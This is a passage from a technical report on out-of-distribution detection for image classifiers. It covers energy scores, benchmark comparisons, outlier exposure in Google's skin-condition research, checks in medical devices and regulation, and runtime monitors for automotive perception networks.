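Liu and colleagues reported their main results as FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones, so a lower score is better. If the carmaker's detector accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar signs and 60 of 200 advertisements, its FPR95 is 30%. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, whereas FPR95 describes it at one that a company might use and can set without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. That threshold may still be a poor choice for a car, since a car that passes 1,000 familiar signs a day would raise 50 false alarms.

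The table gives average FPR95 over six sets of OOD images. The last two methods train on examples of unusual images, and the others don't retrain the classifier.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 (%) | Trained on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Energy score | 33.0 | 73.6 |
| ODIN | 35.7 | 74.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1 | 54.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 47.6 |

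The energy score cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 points, but average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, because the score ranked images better around the 95% threshold and worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 it still accepted nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar images, which is too many for a detector used alone.

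### Training for an energy gap

The fine-tuning version continues training the classifier on normal images and a collection of unusual ones. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L_energy = mean of [max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)]² + mean of [max(0, m_out − E(x_out))]².

Here x_in is a normal image and x_out is an unusual one. The penalty pushes the energy of normal images below m_in and the energy of unusual images above m_out. Suppose m_in is −23 and m_out is −5. A normal image with energy −20 is 3 above its limit and adds 3² = 9 to the penalty, while an unusual image with energy −9 is 4 below its limit and adds 4² = 16. Images on the right side of their limits add nothing. The limits only make sense if m_in is lower than m_out, so the paper's list of values to try seems to have the labels swapped.

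Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 and trained for 10 passes. They took the unusual images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. Classification error stayed at about 5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains for low confidence on unusual images, used the same data but missed more than twice as many unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

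### Nudged pixels and distances between features

ODIN still uses the softmax probability, but first divides the logits by a large temperature and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. Familiar images are expected to respond more to this shift. Finding the direction takes an extra backward pass through the network. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured running times on one CIFAR-100 benchmark of 267 seconds for ODIN, 92 for the energy score and 77 for MSP.

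Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors use a network's features instead, the list of numbers that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method finds the average features μ_y of each class y and measures how far the new input's features h are from the nearest average:

d(x) = min over y of (h − μ_y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_y).

The matrix C describes how the features normally vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 4 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 1. An input 4 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary, but an input 4 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of 16, which is very unusual.

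*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, proposed detectors that measure the distance from an input's features to those of the k-th closest training example. Unlike some earlier detectors, they don't assume that each class forms a roughly oval cloud. They have to store features from the training data, which takes memory and gives an attacker a way to extract private information. That privacy risk would matter to a hospital.

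### OpenOOD: one set of rules for all detectors

By 2022 it was hard to tell which detector was best, because researchers tested them on different images and sometimes tuned them on the test set. Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD, an open benchmark that runs many methods under the same conditions. The team included Hendrycks, energy score co-creator Yixuan Li, and two researchers from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Among the 35 methods compared in the first version, those that work on a finished classifier generally did no worse than those that need special training, which helps companies that don't want to retrain their models.

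In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) made evaluation stricter by using different OOD classes for tuning and testing, and by excluding test sets with obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. One of the excluded sets, LSUN-Resize, was among the six in the energy score's original tests. Without that set, the energy score still outperforms MSP on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 34% against 51%.

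The table gives AUROC for near-OOD images and for far-OOD images, which resemble the training classes less. ReAct and ASH are later methods that alter the network's internal activations and then usually compute the energy score. ReAct caps very large activations, while ASH removes most activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near (%) | CIFAR-10, far (%) | ImageNet, near (%) | ImageNet, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
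| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best on every benchmark. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The energy score beat MSP by about four points on far-OOD ImageNet images but not on near-OOD ones, and MaxLogit matched it. Mahalanobis distance, the best method without retraining in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, was barely better than guessing on near-OOD ImageNet images. The gap between near- and far-OOD results on ImageNet is large partly because Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how hard they were for detectors.

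A detector's performance also depends on the network. ReAct and ASH lost much of their advantage on vision transformers, a newer type of network, while a refined version of Mahalanobis distance worked better on transformers than on older networks. MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct added little running time, but nearest neighbours and ASH could add far more. A carmaker would have to test detectors on its own classifier, images and hardware, because a public benchmark's ranking may not hold for them.

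Augmentation during training also helped. With AugMix, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest of any combination in the comparison. A company that trained with AugMix to improve accuracy on degraded images would also get this benefit.

Detectors did worse on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, artistic renditions from ImageNet-R and new photographs from ImageNetV2 to the normal images, which a good detector should accept because the objects belong to known classes. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. In the carmaker's system, such a detector might reject a stop sign in fog that the classifier would have classified correctly.

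FPR95 also means different things in these papers. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Liu and colleagues' figure is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones. Results from single runs can confuse comparisons too. The energy score's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 71.3% in the first version of OpenOOD, which ran each method once, and 80.9% in the second, which averaged three runs on partly different data.

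### Libraries that include the energy score

Engineers can now install the energy score with one command as part of a library developed at the University of Magdeburg, which Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier presented in *PyTorch-OOD*. The library's page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, opens with an example that loads a network fine-tuned with Liu and colleagues' energy loss and scores images by energy. Version 0.3.0 offers about 30 detectors, including one from 2025. The page includes advice against using Tiny Images, the source of Liu and colleagues' unusual images, and a warning that the legal position of pretrained models in commercial services is unclear. A company would have to address both issues before using the example network in a product.

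The Oodeel library has a more direct link to industry. Paul Novello created it as part of DEEL, a research project on trustworthy AI that a technology institute in Toulouse started in 2018, according to his home page. He wrote it to support DEEL's research and to encourage the project's industrial partners to adopt these detectors, according to its PyPI page. Oodeel includes 15 methods, among them MSP, the energy score, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, and works with both PyTorch and TensorFlow. ANITI (2024), the AI institute that DEEL belongs to, cited safety-critical uses when promoting a session on Oodeel.

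Oodeel has a small public following. It had 56 stars and two forks on GitHub in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, but these figures don't count companies that install the package without starring or forking it. *OODKit*, a newer library listed on PyPI, also includes the energy score and accepts object-detection data as well as classification data.

This is adoption in software libraries, the first of the five degrees set out earlier. The libraries' pages mention no product that runs the energy score, and Oodeel's page lists adoption by the partners as a goal but doesn't report that any of them has used it. Companies have been more visible in the research, but the results for OpenOOD and Panasonic Automotive's detector both come from public test images.

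### Uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity

OpenOOD compared detectors to find better ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued that a better formula won't solve the problem. The lead researcher is Yucen Lily Li of New York University, not the Yixuan Li who worked on the energy score. One member of the team works at the US bank Capital One.

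They argue that a network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two. An aeroplane may happen to have the features that indicate a dog, and the network will then confidently label it a dog. Scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so both will make mistakes that no choice of threshold can fix.

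Li and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate on those three classes. But its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

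Li and colleagues then estimated how much of this error any detector could avoid. They took the features of several ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier, which they called an oracle, to separate normal images from OOD ones. The oracle learned from examples of both, an advantage that a real detector lacks, but it still made many mistakes on difficult test sets. Even with the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of web images, its error was more than 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but the oracle was linear, so it could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the figure is only an estimate of the lowest possible error.

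Real detectors did worse than the oracle partly because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed OOD examples to find those combinations, and the combinations that worked best on one OOD test set made detection worse on others, so a company that doesn't know what its system will encounter can't choose them in advance.

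Logit-based detectors failed in two ways. Some normal ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network has good reason to be unsure which label to give. The detectors separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also failed on some unfamiliar inputs that the network classified confidently. All of them were close to chance on pictures of striped textures, for example. Across 14 networks, MSP, MaxLogit, the energy score and a related measure accepted on average more than 60% of OOD images at the 95% threshold.

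Describing logit-based scores as measures of uncertainty fits MSP better than the energy score, which can differ between two inputs with identical class probabilities. But the energy score failed in the same experiments.

The figures were even worse in a test on text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers. Accepting its examples may be right if the model answers them correctly, so the SNLI result is weaker evidence than the result on striped textures.

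### Why the usual remedies fall short

A class for "everything else" can miss unfamiliar objects that look more like a known class than like its own training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The carmaker's fifth class would have the same weakness. Outlier exposure also made one network over 10% less accurate on familiar objects in altered conditions.

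Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though the world still contains just as many unfamiliar objects. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made detectors based on this uncertainty worse.

Modelling how common each input is doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose normal inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual. But if normal and OOD inputs are equally common, −2 is almost certainly normal and 2 is probably OOD. The best detector ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, but finding that rule requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie. The same objection would apply to Liu and colleagues' appeal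 to probability even if energy tracked probability perfectly.

Li and colleagues are right that these scores can't guarantee to catch unfamiliar inputs, and their experiments show that failures are common. The scores may still be worth using if they take almost no compute, since many detectors in OpenOOD reached about 90% AUROC on far-OOD ImageNet images. Companies also often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. If a classifier scores two objects in a normal photograph about equally, it may be sensible to send the photograph to a person. A confident mistake on an unfamiliar input is more serious, and neither logit-based nor feature-based scores reliably prevent it.

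### Detectors built on vision-language models

Li and colleagues found that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and vision-language models take this approach much further. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. A user can change the classes by editing the descriptions, without retraining the model. If even the highest probability is low, that suggests none of the descriptions fits the image.

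In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP without any training on ImageNet. It was much better at detecting far-OOD images than an ordinary network of similar size trained on ImageNet, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. The only detector they knew of that was designed for CLIP amounted to MSP. They also tested DINOv2, which learns from images alone, after adding a single layer trained on the ImageNet classes. It beat the ordinary network on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

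*Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), puts detectors built on large pretrained models in a separate category. It divides them by how many examples of the normal classes the user supplies: none, a few, or a full training set. Because some need no examples, a company that has only a list of class names can build a detector, which was not possible with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours.

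These models also change what "out-of-distribution" means. CLIP's training data probably included many pizza advertisements, so an image of one is OOD only because the carmaker's list has no description for it. The aeroplane problem is less severe, since training encouraged the model to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from dogs. The detector still has to decide whether a new object is different enough from everything on the list, which remains hard when the object closely resembles something on it.

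Research on the older approach has also continued. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites ReAct, the nearest-neighbour method, the refined Mahalanobis method and studies of medical images.

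## Outlier exposure, Google's skin-condition classifier and medical products

Most of the detectors described so far are trained only on normal inputs. Outlier exposure also trains the classifier on examples of unusual ones. It suits organisations that already have some of these examples. Hospitals, for instance, often have photographs of many rare diseases but too few of each to train a classifier to recognise them. Outlier exposure doesn't fix the basic weakness of such detectors, because no set of examples covers every input a system may receive. Google tested the idea on skin conditions shortly before it announced a skin app for the public.

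### A penalty for confidence on unusual inputs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = mean of L(f(x), y) + λ · mean of L_OE(f(x′)).

Here x is a normal input with the label y, x′ is an unusual input from a separate collection, f gives the classifier's probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the new term. If the system uses maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its detector, the new term for K classes is

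L_OE = −(1/K) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(x′).

L_OE is lowest when all the classes get the same probability. The carmaker's four-class network gave the pizza advertisement probabilities of 93%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 0.6%, which makes L_OE about 3.07. If each class got 25%, L_OE would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Training on such advertisements therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities, which give a low MSP.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took finished classifiers and trained them for more passes through the data, 10 for images and two for text. The unusual inputs came from 80 Million Tiny Images for small photographs, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes for larger ones, and Wikipedia for text. The anomalies used for testing came from other datasets, so the classifiers had to generalise to new kinds of anomaly. The table gives the average AUROC.

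| Normal data | MSP (%) | MSP with outlier exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Outlier exposure also reduced false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged 9.5% of normal images, down from 34.9%.

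The results depended heavily on which unusual inputs the network trained on. Normal images with added noise didn't help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real photographs raised it to 97.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked almost as well as the full collection. The unusual inputs didn't have to resemble the anomalies in the test; for example, a house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training with ordinary photographs as the unusual inputs.

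Outlier exposure also helped a different kind of detector that estimates how probable each image is. After training on CIFAR-10, this model assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers as outliers was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Outlier exposure raised it to 75.8%, which is still modest.

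The Future of Life Institute funded the research. The acknowledgement doesn't identify the grant, but the subject closely matches Dietterich's proposal on unfamiliar objects.

### Google's 26 common conditions and 199 rare ones

Many of those tests used anomalies that look nothing like the normal data, but a rare rash can look very much like a common one. Roy, Ren and colleagues studied this near-OOD problem at Google in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021). Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who had also worked on deep ensembles and AugMix, helped lead the project.

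The researchers used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants had taken up to six photographs for each case with ordinary digital cameras, and dermatologists had supplied the diagnoses. The researchers treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as normal. The other 199 conditions made up about a fifth of the cases, and some had only one case.

Roy and colleagues then put 68 of the rare conditions in the training set, 66 in the tuning set and 65 in the test set, with no condition in more than one set. If they had divided the cases at random, the same rare disease could have appeared in both training and testing, and the score would have been a poor measure of how the classifier handles diseases it has never seen. The split makes the test harder than real use, where some of the rare conditions in a clinic will have been in the training data. The sets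 also had similar mixes of skin types and of medical risk.

### One reject class or 68

One simple way to use the rare cases is to add a 27th class for all of them, which Google's team called a reject bucket. But these conditions have little in common except rarity, so one class is a poor fit. The team instead gave each of the 68 training conditions its own class, for 94 classes in total, and used a hierarchical outlier loss:

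loss = L_fine + λ · L_coarse.

L_fine is −ln of the probability of the correct condition. L_coarse is −ln of the probability of the correct group, common or rare, where a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions.

Suppose a photograph shows one of the rare training conditions, and the network assigns 10% to that condition, 50% to the other rare ones and 40% to the common ones. L_fine is −ln 0.10, or 2.30, and L_coarse is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If 20 percentage points then move from the common conditions to the wrong rare ones, L_fine stays the same but L_coarse falls to 0.22. L_coarse thus trains the network to classify a case as rare even when it gets the specific condition wrong. The network has to do the same for a disease absent from training, which it cannot identify. The detector's score is the total probability of the rare group.

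The table compares methods on the same underlying network. Accuracy is the share of common conditions that the network diagnosed correctly.

| Method | AUROC (%) | False positives at 95% detection (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| Single reject class | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| 68 rare classes, no coarse term | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
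| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |

In Google's skin-condition classifier, outlier exposure in its original form barely improved on maximum softmax probability (MSP), and a single reject class did better. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had found reject classes less competitive than outlier exposure. The most likely explanation for the difference is that rare and common skin conditions look alike. Training a network to be uncertain about a rare rash does little to help it distinguish the rash from eczema, whereas a reject-class label trains it to detect the differences.

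Most of the gain over the single reject class came from using separate classes. The coarse term added about one point of AUROC and cut false positives by seven points, but its weight, λ, had to be small. With λ at 1, AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy to 50.5%. Training on more rare diseases also raised AUROC steadily, from 73.1% with 17 diseases to 79.4% with all 68, so a larger collection might have raised it further.

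### What 79% means in a clinic

An AUROC of 79.4% means that the detector ranks a random case of a rare disease as more unusual than a random case of a common one about four times in five, not that it catches 79% of rare cases. Both the share it catches and the number of false alarms depend on the threshold.

Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have rare conditions, which is roughly the proportion in Google's data. Roy and colleagues appear to count rare cases as the positives. If so, a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 65.9% of common cases. The detector would refer 190 patients with rare conditions and about 527 with common ones to dermatologists. The classifier would handle the other 283, ten of whom would have a rare condition. That group is much safer than the original 1,000, but the dermatologists would still see more than 70% of the patients.

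Google's best system averaged five networks trained in different ways. It had an AUROC of 83.0% and a false-positive rate of 61.4%, so the clinic would make about 36 fewer needless referrals. For rare conditions that can cause death or permanent harm, AUROC reached 89.2%, against 81.6% for an ensemble with a single reject class. This is encouraging, but the test had only 64 such cases. AUROC for the darkest skin types was 94.3%, but the test included only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones in that group, too few to support any conclusion.

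To compare different kinds of mistake, the researchers used a table of penalties, which Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, also presented on Google's research blog:

| True condition | System gives a diagnosis | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have rare conditions, and the classifier is right about three-quarters of the common cases it diagnoses. Each wrong diagnosis adds 1 to the penalty, and each abstention on a common case adds 0.5. If the classifier always answers, it gets 20 common cases and all 20 rare cases wrong, for a penalty of 40. If it always abstains, the 80 common cases also give a penalty of 40. With a detector that makes it abstain on 14 of the rare cases and 20 of the common ones, the penalty is 31, made up of 6 for the missed rare cases,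 10 for the needless abstentions, and 15 for wrong diagnoses among the remaining 60 common cases.

With these penalties, the system should abstain if the chance that its answer is right is below (1 + r)/2, where r is the probability that the condition is rare. If r is zero, this is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining, and the system should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. If r is 20%, the threshold rises to 60%, because abstaining on a rare case carries no penalty.

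Google's ensemble had its lowest total penalty when it caught 92% of the rare cases. But 44% of the cases in the test set were rare, about twice the share in the full data. In an ordinary clinic, needless abstentions would make up more of the total penalty, so the best threshold would probably be less strict. The table also gives the same penalty for mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole as for confusing two mild rashes. Roy and Ren described the penalties as simplifications meant to reflect users' trust in the model.

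### DermAssist and Google Lens

Google previewed its skin app, later known as DermAssist, in May 2021, a month after the research paper appeared. Users upload three photographs and answer questions, and the app lists possible matches from 288 conditions, according to HTN's *Google previews AI dermatology assistant tool* (2021). The app had a CE mark as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class in Europe. Analytics Drift reported that when Google announced a skin feature for its image-search tool Lens in 2023, DermAssist was still in limited release and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed it.

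Yuan Liu, the technical lead for DermAssist, and Peggy Bui, a project manager, both co-wrote the detector paper. According to Liu's Google Research profile, *Yuan Liu*, her published work led to DermAssist and the Lens feature. This link between research and product is closer than most in the history of these methods, but the profile lists many papers and doesn't identify which contributed to either product.

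The best clue is a MedCity News report, which said the app's algorithm flags cases where it is still "learning" and may be less certain. The hierarchical detector could produce such a flag, but so could a plain confidence threshold or a reject class. Google's earlier classifier, which the paper's baseline follows, seems to have had a reject class already.

The published detector could not have gone into the app unchanged, because the app covered 288 conditions and the whole research dataset had only 225. Some diseases that counted as unfamiliar in the experiment were probably on the app's list. No public record shows that either DermAssist or Lens uses the hierarchical loss or any other form of outlier exposure.

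Later Google research tried to reduce the problem by training the classifier on more diseases. In a 2025 paper, Rajeev Rikhye and colleagues tested a skin model on cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The correct condition was among its top three answers for 74% of photographs taken in clinics and 71% of those taken by patients. Retraining only the last layer, with extra data that included rarer conditions, raised these figures to 86% and 84%. This helps with rare diseases for which a hospital can find examples, but the hospital would still need a detector for the rest.

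### Image checks in medical devices

A medical device can reject three kinds of unsuitable input. The easiest to detect is the wrong type of image, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. Next is the right type of image, but of poor quality. The hardest is a clear image of the right type showing a disease the model was not trained to recognize. Google's experiment covered only this third kind, whereas a manufacturer that advertises "input checks" may mean checks for either of the first two.

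DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, shows the difference clearly. It assesses skin lesions for cancer, and health services may act on its output without review by a clinician. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) describe three steps for version 5.0:

1. DERM checks that each image shows skin and is of the expected type, either an ordinary close-up or one taken through a dermoscope, a special magnifying lens.
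2. It rejects images that are too dark or too blurred, and returns an error message with the reason.
3. It analyses the remaining images and returns a suspected diagnosis and, where applicable, a referral recommendation.

The first step is a form of OOD detection, though Skin Analytics doesn't name the method behind it. It is also a documented part of a product in use, a further stage of adoption than Google's detector is known to have reached. But neither check tests for unfamiliar diseases. The company warns that DERM does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. A sharp, well-lit photograph of such a cancer would presumably pass both checks and reach a classifier that has no category for it.

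Under the instructions, people should not submit other unsuitable cases, including patients under 18, ulcerated lesions, and lesions under nails or on the soles of the feet. DERM stands for Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy, but the name alone doesn't show that DERM uses disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty.

DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, also relies on its users to recognise cases it wasn't tested on. It helps clinicians assess lesions for the three most common skin cancers. In its published decision, the FDA (2024) noted that the device had not been tested on rare skin cancers and said that clinicians should not use it on lesions that suggest one. This protects patients only if the clinician already suspects a rare cancer, so an out-of-distribution detector would be most useful when the clinician does not.

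No public record shows that DERM or DermaSensor can detect a disease it was not trained on. A stricter regulatory class does not imply that a product has such a detector. According to *Regulatory information* from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, DERM was certified in Class IIa in 2022, while three competing skin products were in the lower Class I.

### What regulators and radiologists ask for

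The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers what manufacturers should submit before they sell an AI device, including a risk assessment, a description of the model and its data, validation results and information on monitoring performance after release. It also includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model and its limits. The draft asked for comments within 90 days and was marked "not for implementation". Even in final form, FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may meet the law's requirements in other ways.

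The agency's own scientists went further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), which combined OOD scores with control charts, a tool factories have long used to spot production faults. Their system computes how far each image's features lie from the average for suitable images, and flags the image if that distance is more than three standard deviations from the usual one. A second chart adds up small deviations over time, so it can catch a gradual change that would not show in any single image.

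The detector separated chest X-rays from other kinds of image with 99.5% accuracy, and CT images taken in the expected plane from others with 91.3%. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, and the system detected the increase within two days. These tests check for the wrong kind of image, which helps explain why the figures are much higher than Google's. Zamzmi and colleagues discuss MSP and outlier exposure as existing approaches, so people at the regulator know the safety researchers' methods. However, the work is research and places no obligation on manufacturers.

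In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) is written for hospitals rather than manufacturers. It recommends four steps: list the AI devices in use, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on problems. It advises hospitals to compare AI results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible, track how often staff disagree with the AI, and look for repeated errors and changes in the patient population. It also recommends particular care after the AI is updated or a new scanner arrives.

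None of the four steps calls for an OOD detector. They would help a hospital find out that a device had become less accurate over several months, perhaps because a new clinic was referring different patients. They would do much less for the first patient with an unfamiliar disease, since an audit happens after the diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists asks suppliers to tell staff which patients and findings a device covers and where it tends to go wrong, so it too relies largely on people to spot unsuitable cases.

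### How much the public record reveals

Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, and few of these seem to report uncertainty in detail. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, wrote that approved systems do not yet widely use methods for measuring uncertainty and often give only a simple confidence score. He recommends that devices refer uncertain cases to a radiologist and flag cases unlike the training data. His article is one radiologist's perspective and does not include a count of devices.

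It would be difficult to count the medical devices that use OOD detection, because public summaries often leave out more basic facts, and a manufacturer that omits those may well have an OOD detector that it doesn't mention. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found no study design for 46.7% of them, no training sample size for 53.3% and no patient demographics for 95.5%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for only about half.

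Evidence that such a detector benefits patients would be even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Only three devices were tested on outcomes such as deaths or serious illness, and those trials assessed whole devices, not individual safety components.

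Medical researchers have also paid more attention to other uses of uncertainty than to OOD detection. *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, a 2024 review, found that 60% of the reported applications concerned detecting a model's failures and 19% concerned calibration. Only a few studies looked at OOD detection.

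## Cars, aircraft and defence: input monitors and robustness tests

A moving car has to respond to an unfamiliar input within moments. Engineers can pair the car's main network with a runtime monitor, which checks each input while the system operates and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, when an input looks abnormal. Researchers at Audi, at the lidar maker Ibeo and at the parts supplier Continental have built such monitors and tested them on recorded images. The US Department of Defense has instead funded open-source test software for its AI programmes.

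### What a monitor can check

A neural network turns an input into internal features, and the features into an output. A monitor can check any of the three. Engineers first run the network on normal data and record the typical values. In use, the monitor compares each new value with that record and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) surveyed monitors that leave the main network unchanged, so a company can add one without retraining the network or risking its certification. They found that checks on inputs catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Checks on internal features reveal more but often need a lot of computation. Checks on outputs are simple but fail when the network is confident and wrong. They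 concluded that no single monitor covers every risk.

Much of this research is still far from use in cars. The survey lists 16 monitors, eight of which were tested at least partly on handwritten digits or the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Audi's monitor for object detectors

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) worked on a more realistic task in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. Their monitor checks PolyYolo, a network that draws boxes around objects in street scenes and labels them. Three of the four researchers were at Audi.

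An earlier version of the monitor, for classifiers, recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each class. That doesn't work well for street scenes, because an image with a car and a pedestrian would count towards both classes, although the pedestrian might affect only a few neurons, and different ones each time. The team therefore recorded one normal range per neuron, regardless of class, assuming that street scenes have most of their content in common.

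For each neuron i, the monitor stores the average response μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ over a set of training images. The normal range runs from μᵢ − kσᵢ to μᵢ + kσᵢ, with k close to 2, which covers about 95% of responses if they follow a bell curve. A neuron with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a normal range of about 2 to 4. For a new image x, the monitor computes

A(x) = share of monitored neurons outside their normal range.

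Even ordinary images push some neurons out of range, so the monitor needs to know how large a share is unusual. In the earlier version, the researchers set that limit by hand. The new version uses a separate set of normal images, the calibration set, and computes

p(x) = share of calibration images whose A is at least as high as A(x).

Suppose 12% of the neurons are out of range for a new image, and only three of 100 calibration images have a share that high. Then p is 3%, and with a threshold of 5% the monitor raises an alarm. The threshold is easy to interpret, because about 5% of normal images should cause false alarms. However, the calibration set has to be large enough, because with only 20 images p changes in steps of five percentage points.

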